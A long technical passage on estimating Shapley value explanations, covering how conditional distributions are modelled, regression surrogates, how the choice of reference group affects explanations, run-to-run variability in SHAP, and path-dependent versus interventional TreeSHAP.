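Even with the wider limit, the number of matching patients falls quickly as more features must match. If the features were independent and normally distributed, a patient with average values on every feature would match about 53 of the 332 training patients on one feature, 8 on two and 1 on three. But in 70% of the orders, a given feature comes after at least three others. The number of matches would fall more slowly if the features were correlated, and faster for unusual patients.

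### Modelling the absent features

Other estimators compensate for the missing matches by making an assumption. Some estimate the conditional distribution, draw the absent values from it and average the model's outputs. Aas and colleagues used such draws in Kernel SHAP without changing the rest of the method, and released their estimators in the R package shapr.

Their simplest assumption is that all the features are jointly normal. The absent features are then normal given the known ones. The linear Gaussian example needed only their conditional mean, but non-linear models also need their conditional covariance:

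$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_{\bar S}\mid x_S)=\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$ If $f$ squares an absent feature with conditional mean $m$ and variance $c$, its average output is $m^2+c$.

A Gaussian copula drops the assumption that each feature is normal by itself. A copula describes how features depend on one another, separately from how each is distributed. The estimator first replaces each value by the normal value with the same rank,

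$$V_j=\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\hat F_j(X_j)\bigr),$$

where $\hat F_j(X_j)$ is the share of training values no larger than $X_j$ and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A measurement at the 90th percentile becomes 1.28. The estimator then draws the absent $V_j$ as in the Gaussian case and converts them back to the original scale. It still assumes that the dependence looks Gaussian after this conversion. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, point out that this rules out features whose extreme values tend to occur together.

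The third estimator of Aas and colleagues stays closer to matching. It gives every training patient a weight that falls with the distance from the explained patient:

$$v(S)\approx\frac{\sum_k w_k\,f(x_S,x^{(k)}_{\bar S})}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_k=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{D_S(x,x^{(k)})^2}{2\sigma^2}\Bigr).$$

The distance $D_S$ between the explained patient $x$ and a training patient $x^{(k)}$ uses only the known features and allows for their correlations. For a single known feature, it is the difference between the two patients' values, measured in standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.1$, a patient 0.1 standard deviations away has weight 0.61, and one 0.3 away has weight 0.01. The method assumes that patients with similar known features have similar distributions of the absent features.

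The bandwidth $\sigma$ plays much the same role as the smoothing limit. As it grows, the weights become equal and the estimate approaches the interventional one. As it shrinks to zero, a patient who is in the training data matches only themselves, and every feature gets equal credit again. Increasing the bandwidth raises bias and lowers variance. Aas and colleagues either choose $\sigma$ by a statistical criterion, which is slow, or fix it at 0.1.

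Generative models learn the conditional distribution without a fixed formula for its shape. The one that Frye and colleagues used for their census and abalone data is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress a row into a few hidden variables $z$ and rebuild it from them. They added a third network, $r$, which guesses $z$ from the known features alone:

$$\hat p(x'\mid x_S)=\int p(x'\mid z)\,r(z\mid x_S)\,dz.$$

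The autoencoder fills in a patient's absent features by drawing $z$ from $r$ and then the features from $p$. Since $p$ draws each feature separately once $z$ is fixed, the hidden variables must account for all the dependence between features. Olsen and colleagues also tested conditional inference trees, which split the training patients into groups by their known features and draw the absent values from the explained patient's group. This method needs a new tree for every coalition, whereas one autoencoder can handle all coalitions.

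### Learning the value function by regression

The other group of estimators doesn't model the absent features at all. Among all possible guesses, the conditional expectation has the smallest expected squared error:

$$v(S)=\arg\min_c\,\mathbb E\bigl[(f(X)-c)^2\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

A regression that predicts $f(x)$ from the features in $S$ therefore estimates $v(S)$. For example, we can estimate the diabetes model's expected prediction when only age and BMI are known by fitting a regression from age and BMI to the model's predictions, not to the patients' outcomes. This assumes that the chosen type of regression can represent how the expected prediction varies with the known features.

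With ten features, this takes 1,022 separate regressions, one for each coalition except the empty and full ones. The alternative is a single surrogate regression that takes every feature as input, with the absent ones masked. Olsen and colleagues train it by applying every coalition to every training row, so 1,000 rows become 254,000 with 8 features and 65.5 million with 16.

A fitted conditional distribution works for any model of the same data, but each new model requires new regressions. Once trained, though, regressions explain new cases much faster. In one of Olsen and colleagues' simulations, the Gaussian estimator took 37 minutes to explain 250 cases, nearly all of it spent running the model. Projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth functions of weighted sums of the features, took 100 seconds to train and half a second to explain all 250.

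### From a wrong distribution to a wrong explanation

Let $e(S)=\hat v(S)-v(S)$ be the error in the estimated value of a coalition. The Shapley formula is linear in $v$, so the error in a feature's Shapley value is

$$\hat\phi_i-\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[e(S\cup\{i\})-e(S)\bigr].$$

If each coalition's value is off by at most $\epsilon$, each Shapley value is off by at most $2\epsilon$. $\epsilon$ depends on how much probability the estimated distribution puts in the wrong place. If the model returns a probability and the estimated distribution misplaces 5% of the probability for every coalition, each $v(S)$ shifts by at most 0.05 and each Shapley value by at most 0.1.

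The full coalition needs no estimate, and the empty one needs only the average prediction. If that average is right, the Shapley values have the correct sum however badly the conditional distributions are estimated, so any excess credit given to one feature is taken from the others. In the linear Gaussian example, estimating the correlation as 0.6 instead of 0.8 gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ Shapley values of 2.3 and 2.7 instead of 2.4 and 2.6.

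On real data nobody knows the true $v(S)$, but it's still possible to rank estimators. Frye and colleagues compare $\hat v(S)$ with the full prediction $f(x)$, averaging the squared difference over cases and coalitions. This works because

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(f-\hat v)^2\bigr]=\mathbb E\bigl[(v-\hat v)^2\bigr]+\mathbb E\bigl[(f-v)^2\bigr],$$

and the last term is the same for every estimator. A difference between two scores is therefore a difference in true squared error.

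For the drug survey, exact matching gave the best achievable score, 0.0436. Interventional values scored 0.0634, the autoencoder 0.0536 and a surrogate neural network 0.0441. The autoencoder closed only about half of the gap between the interventional score and the best achievable one, while the surrogate closed almost all of it. The surrogate also scored better on the other three datasets.

### Which estimator does best

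Aas and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated data, where they could compute the true Shapley values. They used 2,000 training rows and 1,000 test cases for each setting. With three features, a linear model and normal data, Kernel SHAP was less accurate than every alternative once the correlation exceeded 0.05, and the Gaussian estimator was generally the best. When the data formed two separate clusters, the kernel-weighted estimator was better than the Gaussian one.

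A harder test had ten skewed features with frequent extreme values, and a boosted-tree model. These were the average absolute errors in the Shapley values:

| Estimator | Error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, ignoring dependence | 1.182 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Kernel-weighted, $\sigma=0.1$ | 0.307 |
| Kernel-weighted up to three known features, then copula | 0.236 |
| Kernel-weighted up to three known features, then Gaussian | 0.199 |

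The combined estimators do well because close neighbours become scarcer as more features are known. The Gaussian estimator did better than the copula even though the data weren't normal, so a Gaussian assumption can be useful even when it is false.

Aas and colleagues then applied the last estimator in the table to a mortgage-default model with 28 features drawn from customers' bank transactions. It agreed closely with Kernel SHAP on two features that were almost independent of the rest, but differed widely on two that were more dependent. For one customer, the group of features that lowered the predicted risk most under Kernel SHAP raised it most under the new estimator. The true observational values are unknown here, so the reason to believe the new estimator's explanation comes from the simulations.

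Olsen and colleagues made a wider comparison. Their main simulations had eight normal features, 1,000 training rows and 250 test cases, with correlations between neighbouring features of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. At zero correlation, ignoring dependence was close to the best choice. At higher correlations, the Gaussian and copula estimators usually performed best, as expected with normal data. Generative models tended to come next at 0.3 and 0.5, but projection pursuit regression overtook them at 0.9. On data from a skewed distribution, the Gaussian estimator did worse, and an autoencoder came second only to an estimator that assumed the correct distribution.

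Linear regression's performance depended heavily on the form of the model. It was the best estimator for a linear model with correlated features, but did poorly when the model contained products of features.

The ranking stayed almost the same with 100 or 5,000 training rows, except that ignoring dependence did relatively better with 100 rows, where the more complex estimators had little data to fit, and worse with 5,000.

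Olsen and colleagues also used the diabetes data, with a linear model built from six combinations of the ten features. The next table gives scores on Frye and colleagues' criterion for this dataset and two others. Lower scores are better. The last row comes from *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, which reused the data and models in February 2026.

| Estimator | Diabetes | Abalone | Red wine |
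|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring dependence | 0.196 | 8.679 | 0.145 |
| Kernel-weighted | 0.143 | 1.540 | 0.088 |
| Gaussian | 0.127 | 1.349 | 0.118 |
| Autoencoder | 0.128 | 1.182 | 0.093 |
| Separate linear regressions | 0.126 | 1.684 | 0.146 |
| Separate random forests | 0.143 | 1.239 | 0.071 |
| TabPFN, best separate version | 0.125 | 1.135 | 0.129 |

On the diabetes data, fitting all 1,022 linear regressions took 1.9 seconds, and almost no other method did better. They did well because $v(S)$ is exactly linear in the known features when the model is linear and the features are jointly normal, and most of the diabetes features look roughly normal. The wine model was a random forest, whose output changes in steps. For that model, linear regressions did no better than ignoring the dependence between features, and random forests were the best estimator. Olsen and colleagues therefore advise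 using a regression of the same form as the model being explained.

### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It takes a new table as context and predicts further rows without retraining. The same network can therefore handle every coalition, which avoids the main computational burden of fitting a separate regression for each one.

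In the simulations with eight normal features, TabPFN was the best of the regression methods, and it beat the generative models at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9. On a version of the abalone data that included the animals' sex, it improved on the autoencoder's score by 3.3%. It took about 4 minutes and the autoencoder took 12 hours, but only TabPFN ran on a graphics processor. For the diabetes patients, TabPFN's gain over linear regression was 0.001.

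The paper describes TabPFN as only slightly worse than tree-based regressions when the model's output changes in steps. That is accurate for the paper's largest dataset, 30,000 census records with 14 features, where TabPFN scored 0.029 after three days and boosted trees scored 0.026 after 35 days. But it understates the gap on the wine data, where TabPFN's best version improved on ignoring dependence by only about a fifth as much as random forests did, and its other versions barely improved on it.

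Using TabPFN as a single surrogate is less reliable. The simplest way is to give it the complete table and mark the absent features as missing in the row to be explained. On the diabetes data, version 2.5 then scored above 0.4, far worse than ignoring dependence, probably because the synthetic tables rarely had whole columns missing. Adding rows with masked features to the context lowered the score to between 0.15 and 0.19.

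### Confidence intervals

All these methods return a single number for each feature, with no indication of how much it would change with another sample of patients. The confidence intervals that Gnasso proposed in September 2026 fill this gap for a feature's overall importance, though not for its value in one patient's explanation. He starts from the expected squared error when only the features in $S$ are known,

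$$V(S)=-\mathbb E\bigl[(f(X)-v(S;X))^2\bigr],$$

where $v(S;X)$ is the observational expectation for case $X$, and takes the Shapley values of $V$. For example, let $f=2x_1+x_3$, where every feature has variance 1, $x_1$ has a correlation of 0.8 with an unread feature $x_2$, and $x_3$ is independent of both. Knowing $x_2$ alone reduces the expected squared error by $(2\cdot0.8)^2=2.56$, and once $x_1$ is known it adds nothing. The importance of $x_2$ is therefore 1.28.

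The obvious estimate of $V$ is biased because, when $v(S)$ is estimated from $B$ random draws, their sampling noise inflates the squared error. Gnasso divides the draws into two halves, computes $f-\hat v$ from each and multiplies the two results. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average.

Gnasso's first simulation showed that the intervals work well for independent features, but they are less reliable when features are correlated. With 500 cases and a correlation of 0.6 between two features, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true importance 93% of the time for one feature and 78% for the other. At a correlation of 0.9, coverage was 73% and 68%, and more data didn't help. Coverage also suffers when the assumed distribution is wrong. It fell to 80% and 88% for two features that tended to be very low together, a pattern a Gaussian copula can't represent.

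Gnasso also proves that, under some regularity conditions, the error in a feature's importance from using a wrong copula is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the fitted copula is from the true one. Halving the bound requires a fourfold reduction in the divergence. In practice the true copula is unknown, so the bound is more useful for understanding how a wrong copula causes error than for calculating the size of that error.

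Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for a group of features with correlations of about 0.9 or more. Aas and colleagues had similarly suggested adding up the Shapley values of strongly dependent features when explaining single predictions.

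## One person compared with different reference groups

Interventional Shapley values avoid the estimation problems of the last section because the values of absent features can come directly from rows of data. Someone still has to choose those rows, which are called the reference group. For a bank applicant, the group could be all the bank's applicants, only those it approved, or only those of the same age as the applicant. Changing the reference group can reverse the sign of a feature's Shapley value, even when the model, the person and the value function stay the same.

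### One comparison per background row

As the running example showed, an interventional value is an average of baseline values. With background rows $b^{(1)},\dots,b^{(K)}$, it is

$$\phi_i(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_i\bigl(x;\,b^{(k)}\bigr).$$

Here $\phi_i(x;b)$ is the Shapley value with the single row $b$ as the baseline. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, proved this for any reference group, and Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, gave a similar proof. The values for each row explain the difference between $f(x)$ and $f(b^{(k)})$, so their averages explain the difference between $f(x)$ and the model's average output for the group.

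In one of Merrick and Taly's examples, a model recommends people for a moving company only if they are male and good at lifting. Among applicants, 50% are both, 40% are men who lift badly and 10% are neither. For a man who lifts well, the interventional values are 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting, although the model treats the two features alike. Compared with someone who has neither feature, he gets ½ for each. Compared with a man who lifts badly, he gets 1 for lifting and 0 for being male, and compared with another man who lifts well, he gets 0 for both. Weighting these values by each group's share of applicants gives $0.1\cdot\tfrac12=0.05$ for being male and $0.1\cdot\tfrac12+0.4\cdot1=0.45$ for lifting. The imbalance arises because nine in ten applicants are men, so being male rarely sets him apart. Merrick and Taly object to it, as Sundararajan and Najmi did to a similar one.

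Observational values don't break up in this way, because each coalition averages over a different set of rows, those that match its known values. Chen, Lundberg and Lee say in a footnote that Merrick and Taly proved an analogous result for the observational expectation, but Merrick and Taly explicitly exclude that expectation because it can give credit to a feature the model never uses.

### One applicant, three groups

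Suppose a bank predicts the risk of default, in per cent, as

$$f=50-0.4\cdot\text{income}-0.5\cdot\text{age}+3\cdot\text{accounts},$$

with income in thousands of dollars. An applicant who is 30, earns $50,000 and has 4 open accounts gets a risk of 27. The table compares this applicant with three groups.

| | Everyone | Approved applicants | Applicants aged 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | 45 | 60 | 35 |
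| Average age | 42 | 44 | 30 |
| Average accounts | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Average predicted risk | 26 | 13 | 39 |
| Value of income | −2 | +4 | −6 |
| Value of age | +6 | +7 | 0 |
| Value of accounts | −3 | +3 | −6 |
| Sum | +1 | +14 | −12 |

The applicant earns more than most people but less than most approved people, so income lowers the risk in one comparison and raises it in the other. All three columns are correct, but a rejected applicant who saw only the first column would learn that income and accounts had helped, and might conclude that age was the only reason for the rejection.

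In a linear model, changing the reference group shifts a feature's Shapley value by the same amount for every applicant. The difference between two applicants' Shapley values for that feature is always $\beta_i(x_i-x_i')$, so an analyst who only wants to know which applicant income helped more can use any reference group.

### When one average row is enough

The table lists only group averages, which are all the linear formula $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ uses from the reference group. Comparing the person with one average applicant therefore gives the same result as comparing them with each member of the group and averaging.

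This fails for other models. Suppose a patient's risk is $d^2$, where $d$ is the difference between their blood pressure and the ideal, and this patient has $d=1$. In the reference group, half the patients have $d=1$ and half have $d=-1$. Everyone has the same risk, so the interventional value of blood pressure is 0. But a patient with the group's average blood pressure would have $d=0$ and no risk, so using that average as the baseline gives a value of 1. Interactions cause errors too. In the running example $4x_1+2x_1x_2$, the average input $(0.5,0.5)$ gives values of 2.75 and 0.75 instead of 2.6 and 0.6.

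For images, people often use an all-black picture as the single baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained an image classifier's output for photographs of a black plane, horse and ostrich. The dark pixels got almost no credit against the black baseline, since replacing black with black changes nothing, but a large share against 1,000 random training images. Chen, Lundberg and Lee call the first result biased. It would be a fair account of how the photograph differs from an all-black image, but few people want that comparison.

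### Choosing the group by the question

Merrick and Taly draw on the finding from psychology that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they suggest comparing it with the essays that got an A−, not with every essay submitted. On this view, the person who wants the explanation should first state a contrastive question ("why this rather than that?"), which then determines the reference group.

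In one test, a LendingClub model gave a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, which led to rejection. The average score was 0.14 for all applications and 0.05 for accepted ones. Recently opened accounts received the largest attribution in both comparisons, 0.10 against all applications and 0.11 against accepted ones. Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received 0.00 against all applications, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 against accepted ones. These three differences are small but far larger than the sampling error.

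Age and sex can dominate an explanation in the same way. Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a neural network on health survey data to predict death within fifteen years, and explained its output for a 74-year-old man. Age and sex mattered most when he was compared with 1,000 people from the whole survey. When he was compared with 1,000 men over 60, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. The researchers recommend clustering people by features that nobody can change, such as age and sex, and using the explained person's own cluster as the reference group. In their test, these explanations better identified the features that changed the prediction. But the test hid each feature by replacing it with the average for older men, which favoured explanations that used older men as the reference group.

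A narrower group can also remove some impossible splices. In the loan example from Lee and colleagues, age determines life stage. A background of 35-year-olds contains only the life stage "middle", so no splice can break that rule, but age and life stage both get zero attribution. RelShap enforces the rule while keeping everyone in the background, so age still gets credit. In tests on several datasets, 64% to 74% of the coalitions that standard estimators evaluated broke at least one such rule.

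### Preferences and cherry-picking

Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, bases the choice of reference group on the reader's aims. The reader specifies which outcomes to compare with, which features to hold fixed and how the others may vary. The best candidate group is the one whose explanation leads to the action with the highest expected benefit for that reader.

One of Watson's cases is Ruth, a loan applicant with a predicted chance of success of 0.73 at a bank that requires 0.74. The average prediction is 0.70, so ordinary Shapley values explain why she did slightly better than average, but she wants to know why she failed. Watson compares her with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. On the log-odds scale, the length of her loan contributes −0.115, and Watson suggests shortening it. Age contributes −0.168, which is larger in magnitude, so the match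 on age can't have been exact. If the model were additive on this scale, removing the loan length's contribution would raise her prediction to about 0.75. Because it isn't, the bank would have to rerun the model with a shorter loan to find out whether she would pass.

Two diabetes patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical records, but Bert would rather cut fat and Ernie would rather cut carbohydrates. With different reference groups, Bert's explanation gives 95 points to BMI and 29 to blood pressure, while Ernie's gives 43 and 67. Each explanation points towards the diet the patient prefers, but this reflects his preference and is not evidence that the diet works.

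People may search for a reference group that supports what they already want to say. Watson also considers a defendant deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS, a risk score that some US judges use in bail decisions. Using a random forest that imitates the score, Watson found that the credit given to race differed more between Black and white defendants when the reference group was 356 young, lower-risk defendants with prior offences than when it was all defendants, so the plaintiff would want to use the smaller group, while the company would want to use everyone.

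Watson replies that some groups are empty, that very small ones give visibly unstable values, and that everyone should state the choices behind an explanation. People can still search among large groups, so most of the protection has to come from stating those choices.

There is also little evidence yet that contrastive backgrounds help readers. One of the eight variants that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested in April 2026 drew its background only from cases whose model output fell in a chosen range. Its explanations were the most concentrated and changed the most when a case crossed the decision boundary. But reviewers found them confusing, and the odds that they rated them clear were 0.68 times the average. The reviewers didn't know which variant they were seeing, and the layout was the same for all eight. A contrastive explanation may well confuse readers who don't know what the case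 is being compared with.

### Averages that hide opposite comparisons

Even a well-chosen reference group can contain rows that give a feature Shapley values of opposite sign. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour. The hour of day had an average Shapley value of only 3 because large positive and negative values cancelled, but in over 60% of the comparisons with single rows it had the largest absolute value of any feature.

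They suggest clustering the single comparisons and reporting an average for each cluster. For a well-educated person whom an income model rated unlikely to earn over $50,000, capital gains had an average value of −0.03. In one cluster, which contained 4.4% of the reference rows, the average for capital gains was −0.70. Since $0.044\cdot(-0.70)\approx-0.03$, nearly all of the overall average came from comparisons with a few people who had large investment profits.

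The single comparisons also show how many rows are enough. If their standard deviation is $s$, a 95% confidence interval for the average is

$$\bar\phi_i\pm1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt K}.$$

With 100 rows, the interval for the hour of day ran from −36 to 15, which implies a standard deviation of about 130. Narrowing it to ±5 rentals would take about 2,600 rows. Merrick and Taly note that the SHAP library displayed a warning when anyone used more than 100 rows.

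### Rerunning the same explanation

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (January 2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much explanations change between repeated runs. They used four datasets on income, credit and diabetes, with 392 to 45,960 rows each, and five kinds of model. Each explanation used 100 background rows. They ran the explainer five times on the same trained model with different random seeds, and separately retrained the model with different seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. They compared every pair of runs.

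On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did, but on the two large ones, rerunning changed them more. For a neural network called FT-Transformer and randomly drawn rows, the three top-ranked features changed in 24% to 30% of reruns on three datasets and in 49% on the fourth, a credit dataset called Give Me Some Credit. On that dataset, the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons. The Shapley values changed little, but many were so close together that small changes reordered them.

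One German loan applicant had a predicted 94% probability of being a bad risk. No feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs, and the number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This was an extreme case. The median applicant in the dataset had three features that stayed in the top three in at least four runs.

These changes could come from sampling the background rows or from sampling the coalitions. Hwang and colleagues do not attribute them to the rows alone, but their results partly separate the two causes. On the three datasets with at most ten features, Kernel SHAP could evaluate every coalition, so the rows are the likely cause. With more rows, changes in the top three fell from 49% to 19% on Give Me Some Credit, using 1,600 rows, and to about zero on the diabetes data, using the full training set. On the German data, which have 16 features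 and 65,536 coalitions, Kernel SHAP sampled 1,024 coalitions, and 9% to 13% of comparisons still differed when the background included every training row.

A popular shortcut is to replace the data with the centres of 100 clusters found by k-means. Chen, Lundberg and Lee instead use k-means to pick a group of real people. A centre is an average, so it has the same fault as the average blood-pressure patient, although the explanations look reliable because the centres barely change between runs. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues compared explanations based on k-means centres and on randomly drawn rows with those based on the full training data. The top three features differed in 89% of cases with the centres and in 6% with the random rows. The shortcut does almost no harm for a linear model, because centres weighted by cluster size have the same mean as the data.

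| What changes between two explanations | Same target? | What removes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly drawn background rows | Yes | More rows |
| Randomly drawn coalitions | Yes | More coalitions |
| K-means centres instead of rows | No | Using the rows themselves |
| Retrained model | No | Keeping one trained model |
| Reference group | No | Agreeing on the question |

Averaging over many runs helps only with the first two rows of the table. With k-means, it makes the attributions more precise, but they still compare the person with a reference group that nobody chose.

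### What to report

To reproduce a set of interventional values, another analyst needs:

- the trained model itself, and whether the explained output is a probability or log odds;
- the question, and the rule that selected the reference group;
- the background rows, or their number, the way they were drawn and any weights;
- any rule that excludes or repairs spliced inputs;
- the estimator, software version, number of coalitions and random seeds;
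- the group's average output, and the range of each value and rank over repeated runs.

Software can treat the same reference group differently, so naming the group isn't enough. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a system that explains alerts by comparing suspicious network traffic with harmless records. The system's Kernel SHAP version repairs spliced records that break network rules, but its versions for trees and neural networks use the same harmless records and don't make that repair. Hwang and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP weights k-means centres by cluster size, while another SHAP estimator counts them equally. They also found that setting a seed for Kernel SHAP didn't make it sample the same coalitions each time.

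Adding the average output to the Shapley values should give back the model's prediction, which allows a quick check. When Hwang and colleagues did this for FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the predictions recovered from two sets of runs differed by as much as 0.216 for the same person. The background can't explain that gap, because the recovered prediction doesn't depend on it.

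## Decision trees: what TreeSHAP averages over

A decision tree can be explained without a reference group, because a trained tree records how many training rows went each way at every split. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses these counts in TreeSHAP, a fast method for single trees and for ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees. A later version of TreeSHAP uses background rows instead, and the two versions can give very different Shapley values for the same tree.

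### Following both branches

The original version of TreeSHAP, usually called path-dependent, starts at the top of the tree. At each split on a feature in $S$, it takes the same branch as the explained case. At other splits, it takes both branches and weights each by its share of the training rows that reached the split. $v(S)$ is the weighted average of the values of the leaves it reaches.

Suppose a decision tree returns 1 if $x_1=x_2=1$ and 0 otherwise. It splits on $x_1$ first, and splits on $x_2$ only if $x_1=1$. In the training data, $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ each make up 45% of the rows, and $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each make up 5%. Half of the rows therefore have $x_1=1$, and 90% of those have $x_2=1$.

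For the input $(1,1)$, the empty coalition has the value $0.5\cdot0.9=0.45$. If only $x_1$ is known, the method follows the branch $x_1=1$ and averages over the split on $x_2$, which gives 0.9. If only $x_2$ is known, it averages over both branches at the top, which gives $0.5\cdot1+0.5\cdot0=0.5$. The next table compares these values with those from a tree that computes the same function but splits on $x_2$ first, and with the two standard expectations.

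| | Path-dependent, $x_1$ first | Path-dependent, $x_2$ first | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v(\emptyset)$ | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| $v(\{1\})$ | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| $v(\{2\})$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| $v(\{1,2\})$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\phi_1$ | 0.475 | 0.075 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| $\phi_2$ | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

The two features are interchangeable in both the model and the data, so both standard expectations give them equal credit. The path-dependent method gives most of the credit to the feature the tree splits on first. In the first column, the counts at the lower split come only from rows with $x_1=1$, so they reflect the correlation between the features. The counts at the top split come from all rows, even when $x_2$ is known. The method therefore uses the observational value for $\{1\}$ and the interventional value for $\{2\}$.

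Lundberg and colleagues designed TreeSHAP partly to remove an effect of split order. An earlier method by Saabas credits each feature on the explained case's path with the change in average output at its split. Here it gives 0.45 to $x_1$ and 0.1 to $x_2$. TreeSHAP averages over all orders of adding features, but the coalition values it averages still depend on the order of splits.

The main example that Lundberg and colleagues used couldn't reveal this. Their tree returns a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and about 0 for everyone else, with the same number of training rows in each leaf. The two symptoms are therefore independent, so all the value functions agree and each symptom gets 30 of the 60 points above the average. When they asked 34 people to divide the 60 points, an equal split was the most common answer.

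They also argued for TreeSHAP on the grounds of consistency, the axiom that Lundberg and Lee had added in 2017. But consistency prevents a feature's value from falling only when none of its contributions to coalitions fall, and a new tree can lower those contributions even if the function depends more on the feature. For example, the tree that splits on $x_2$ first gives $x_2$ a value of 0.475. If we add $0.1x_2$ to the function, so that the output depends more on $x_2$, and compute the new function with a tree that splits on $x_1$ first, the value of $x_2$ falls to 0.105. Training tends to put the more informative feature at the top, so this reversal is unlikely, but consistency doesn't rule it out.

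### Two trees that fit equally well

Although training produces only one tree, what an equivalent tree would have given still matters, because training might almost as easily have produced that one. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, give an example with two features between −1 and 1. The model returns 2.03 whenever $x_2$ is negative. When $x_2$ is positive, it returns 1 if $x_1$ is negative and 2 if $x_1$ is positive. One tree splits on $x_2$ first and the other on $x_1$, and the probabilities in the example make these first splits almost equally good by the measures training uses to choose a split.

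For the 27% of cases with negative $x_1$ and positive $x_2$, the path-dependent values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are −0.49 and −0.25 in the first tree, and −0.29 and −0.45 in the second. The interventional values are −0.395 and −0.345 in both trees. A larger training set wouldn't remove the difference between the path-dependent values, because it would only make the counts more precise.

The example matters for lending, where Filom and colleagues work, because the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. With path-dependent values, the top factor listed could depend on which of two nearly tied splits came first, even though either tree would give every applicant the same score.

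Path-dependent values, like interventional ones, are always zero for a feature that no tree splits on, however strongly it is correlated with the other features. This is another reason not to treat path-dependent values as observational.

### One background row at a time

Interventional TreeSHAP splices the explained case with background rows, but it doesn't have to run the tree on every splice. *WOODELF-HD*, a 2026 paper on deep trees, describes the main shortcut, which is to look at one leaf and one background row at a time. Let $A$ be the features on the path to the leaf whose conditions only the explained case meets, and let $B$ be those whose conditions only the background row meets. If neither row meets the conditions for some feature, no splice can reach the leaf. Otherwise, a splice reaches it exactly when all features in $A$ are known and all features in $B$ are absent.

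If the leaf returns $c$, and $A$ and $B$ have $a$ and $b$ members, the leaf adds

$$c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\quad\text{to each feature in }A,\qquad -c\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\quad\text{to each feature in }B.$$

The first fraction is the chance that, in a random order, a given member of $A$ comes after the rest of $A$ and before all of $B$, which is when the splice starts to reach the leaf. The second is the chance that a given member of $B$ comes after all of $A$ and before the rest of $B$, which is when the splice stops reaching the leaf. Summing these amounts over the leaves and averaging over the background rows gives the exact interventional values for that background. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives the first complete proof that the algorithm works.

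In the example above, only one leaf returns 1. Against the background row $(0,0)$, both features are in $A$ and each gets 1/2. Feature 1 gets 1 against $(0,1)$, feature 2 gets 1 against $(1,0)$, and neither gets anything against $(1,1)$. Each feature's average is therefore $0.45\cdot\tfrac12+0.05\cdot1=0.275$.

The path-dependent version used to be clearly faster. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, its running time per case grows with $TLD^2$, while the interventional version's grows with $TL$ times the number of background rows. With trees of depth 6 and 1,000 background rows, $TL$ is multiplied by 36 in the path-dependent version and by 1,000 in the interventional version.

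*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) removes most of this advantage with an algorithm called WOODELF. All background rows that meet the same conditions on the path to a leaf have the same effect there, so WOODELF counts them once and reuses the counts for every case. It explained 3 million cases against 5 million background rows, with 127 features, in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. The fastest earlier method, on any hardware, took 44 minutes. In the complexity formulas in *Woodelf++* (2026), the interventional version adds only a single pass over the background rows to the path-dependent one. Both formulas contain a factor of $3^D$, where $D$ is the tree depth, so deep trees needed separate treatment in *WOODELF-HD* (2026).

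For some trees, interventional values can be computed without the background rows. The CatBoost library builds symmetric trees, which use the same feature and threshold at every split on a level, so their leaves divide the inputs into a full grid. Filom and colleagues show that the leaf counts of such a tree are enough to compute these values. The leaf counts of the three-leaf tree in the example are not enough, because all rows with $x_1=0$ share a single leaf, and its count doesn't show how many of them have $x_2=1$.

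### How hard exact values are to compute

Each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions, so evaluating them all takes exponential time. The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP instead tracks what share of the coalitions of each size reaches each leaf. This lets it run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. In the 2018 paper, it explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

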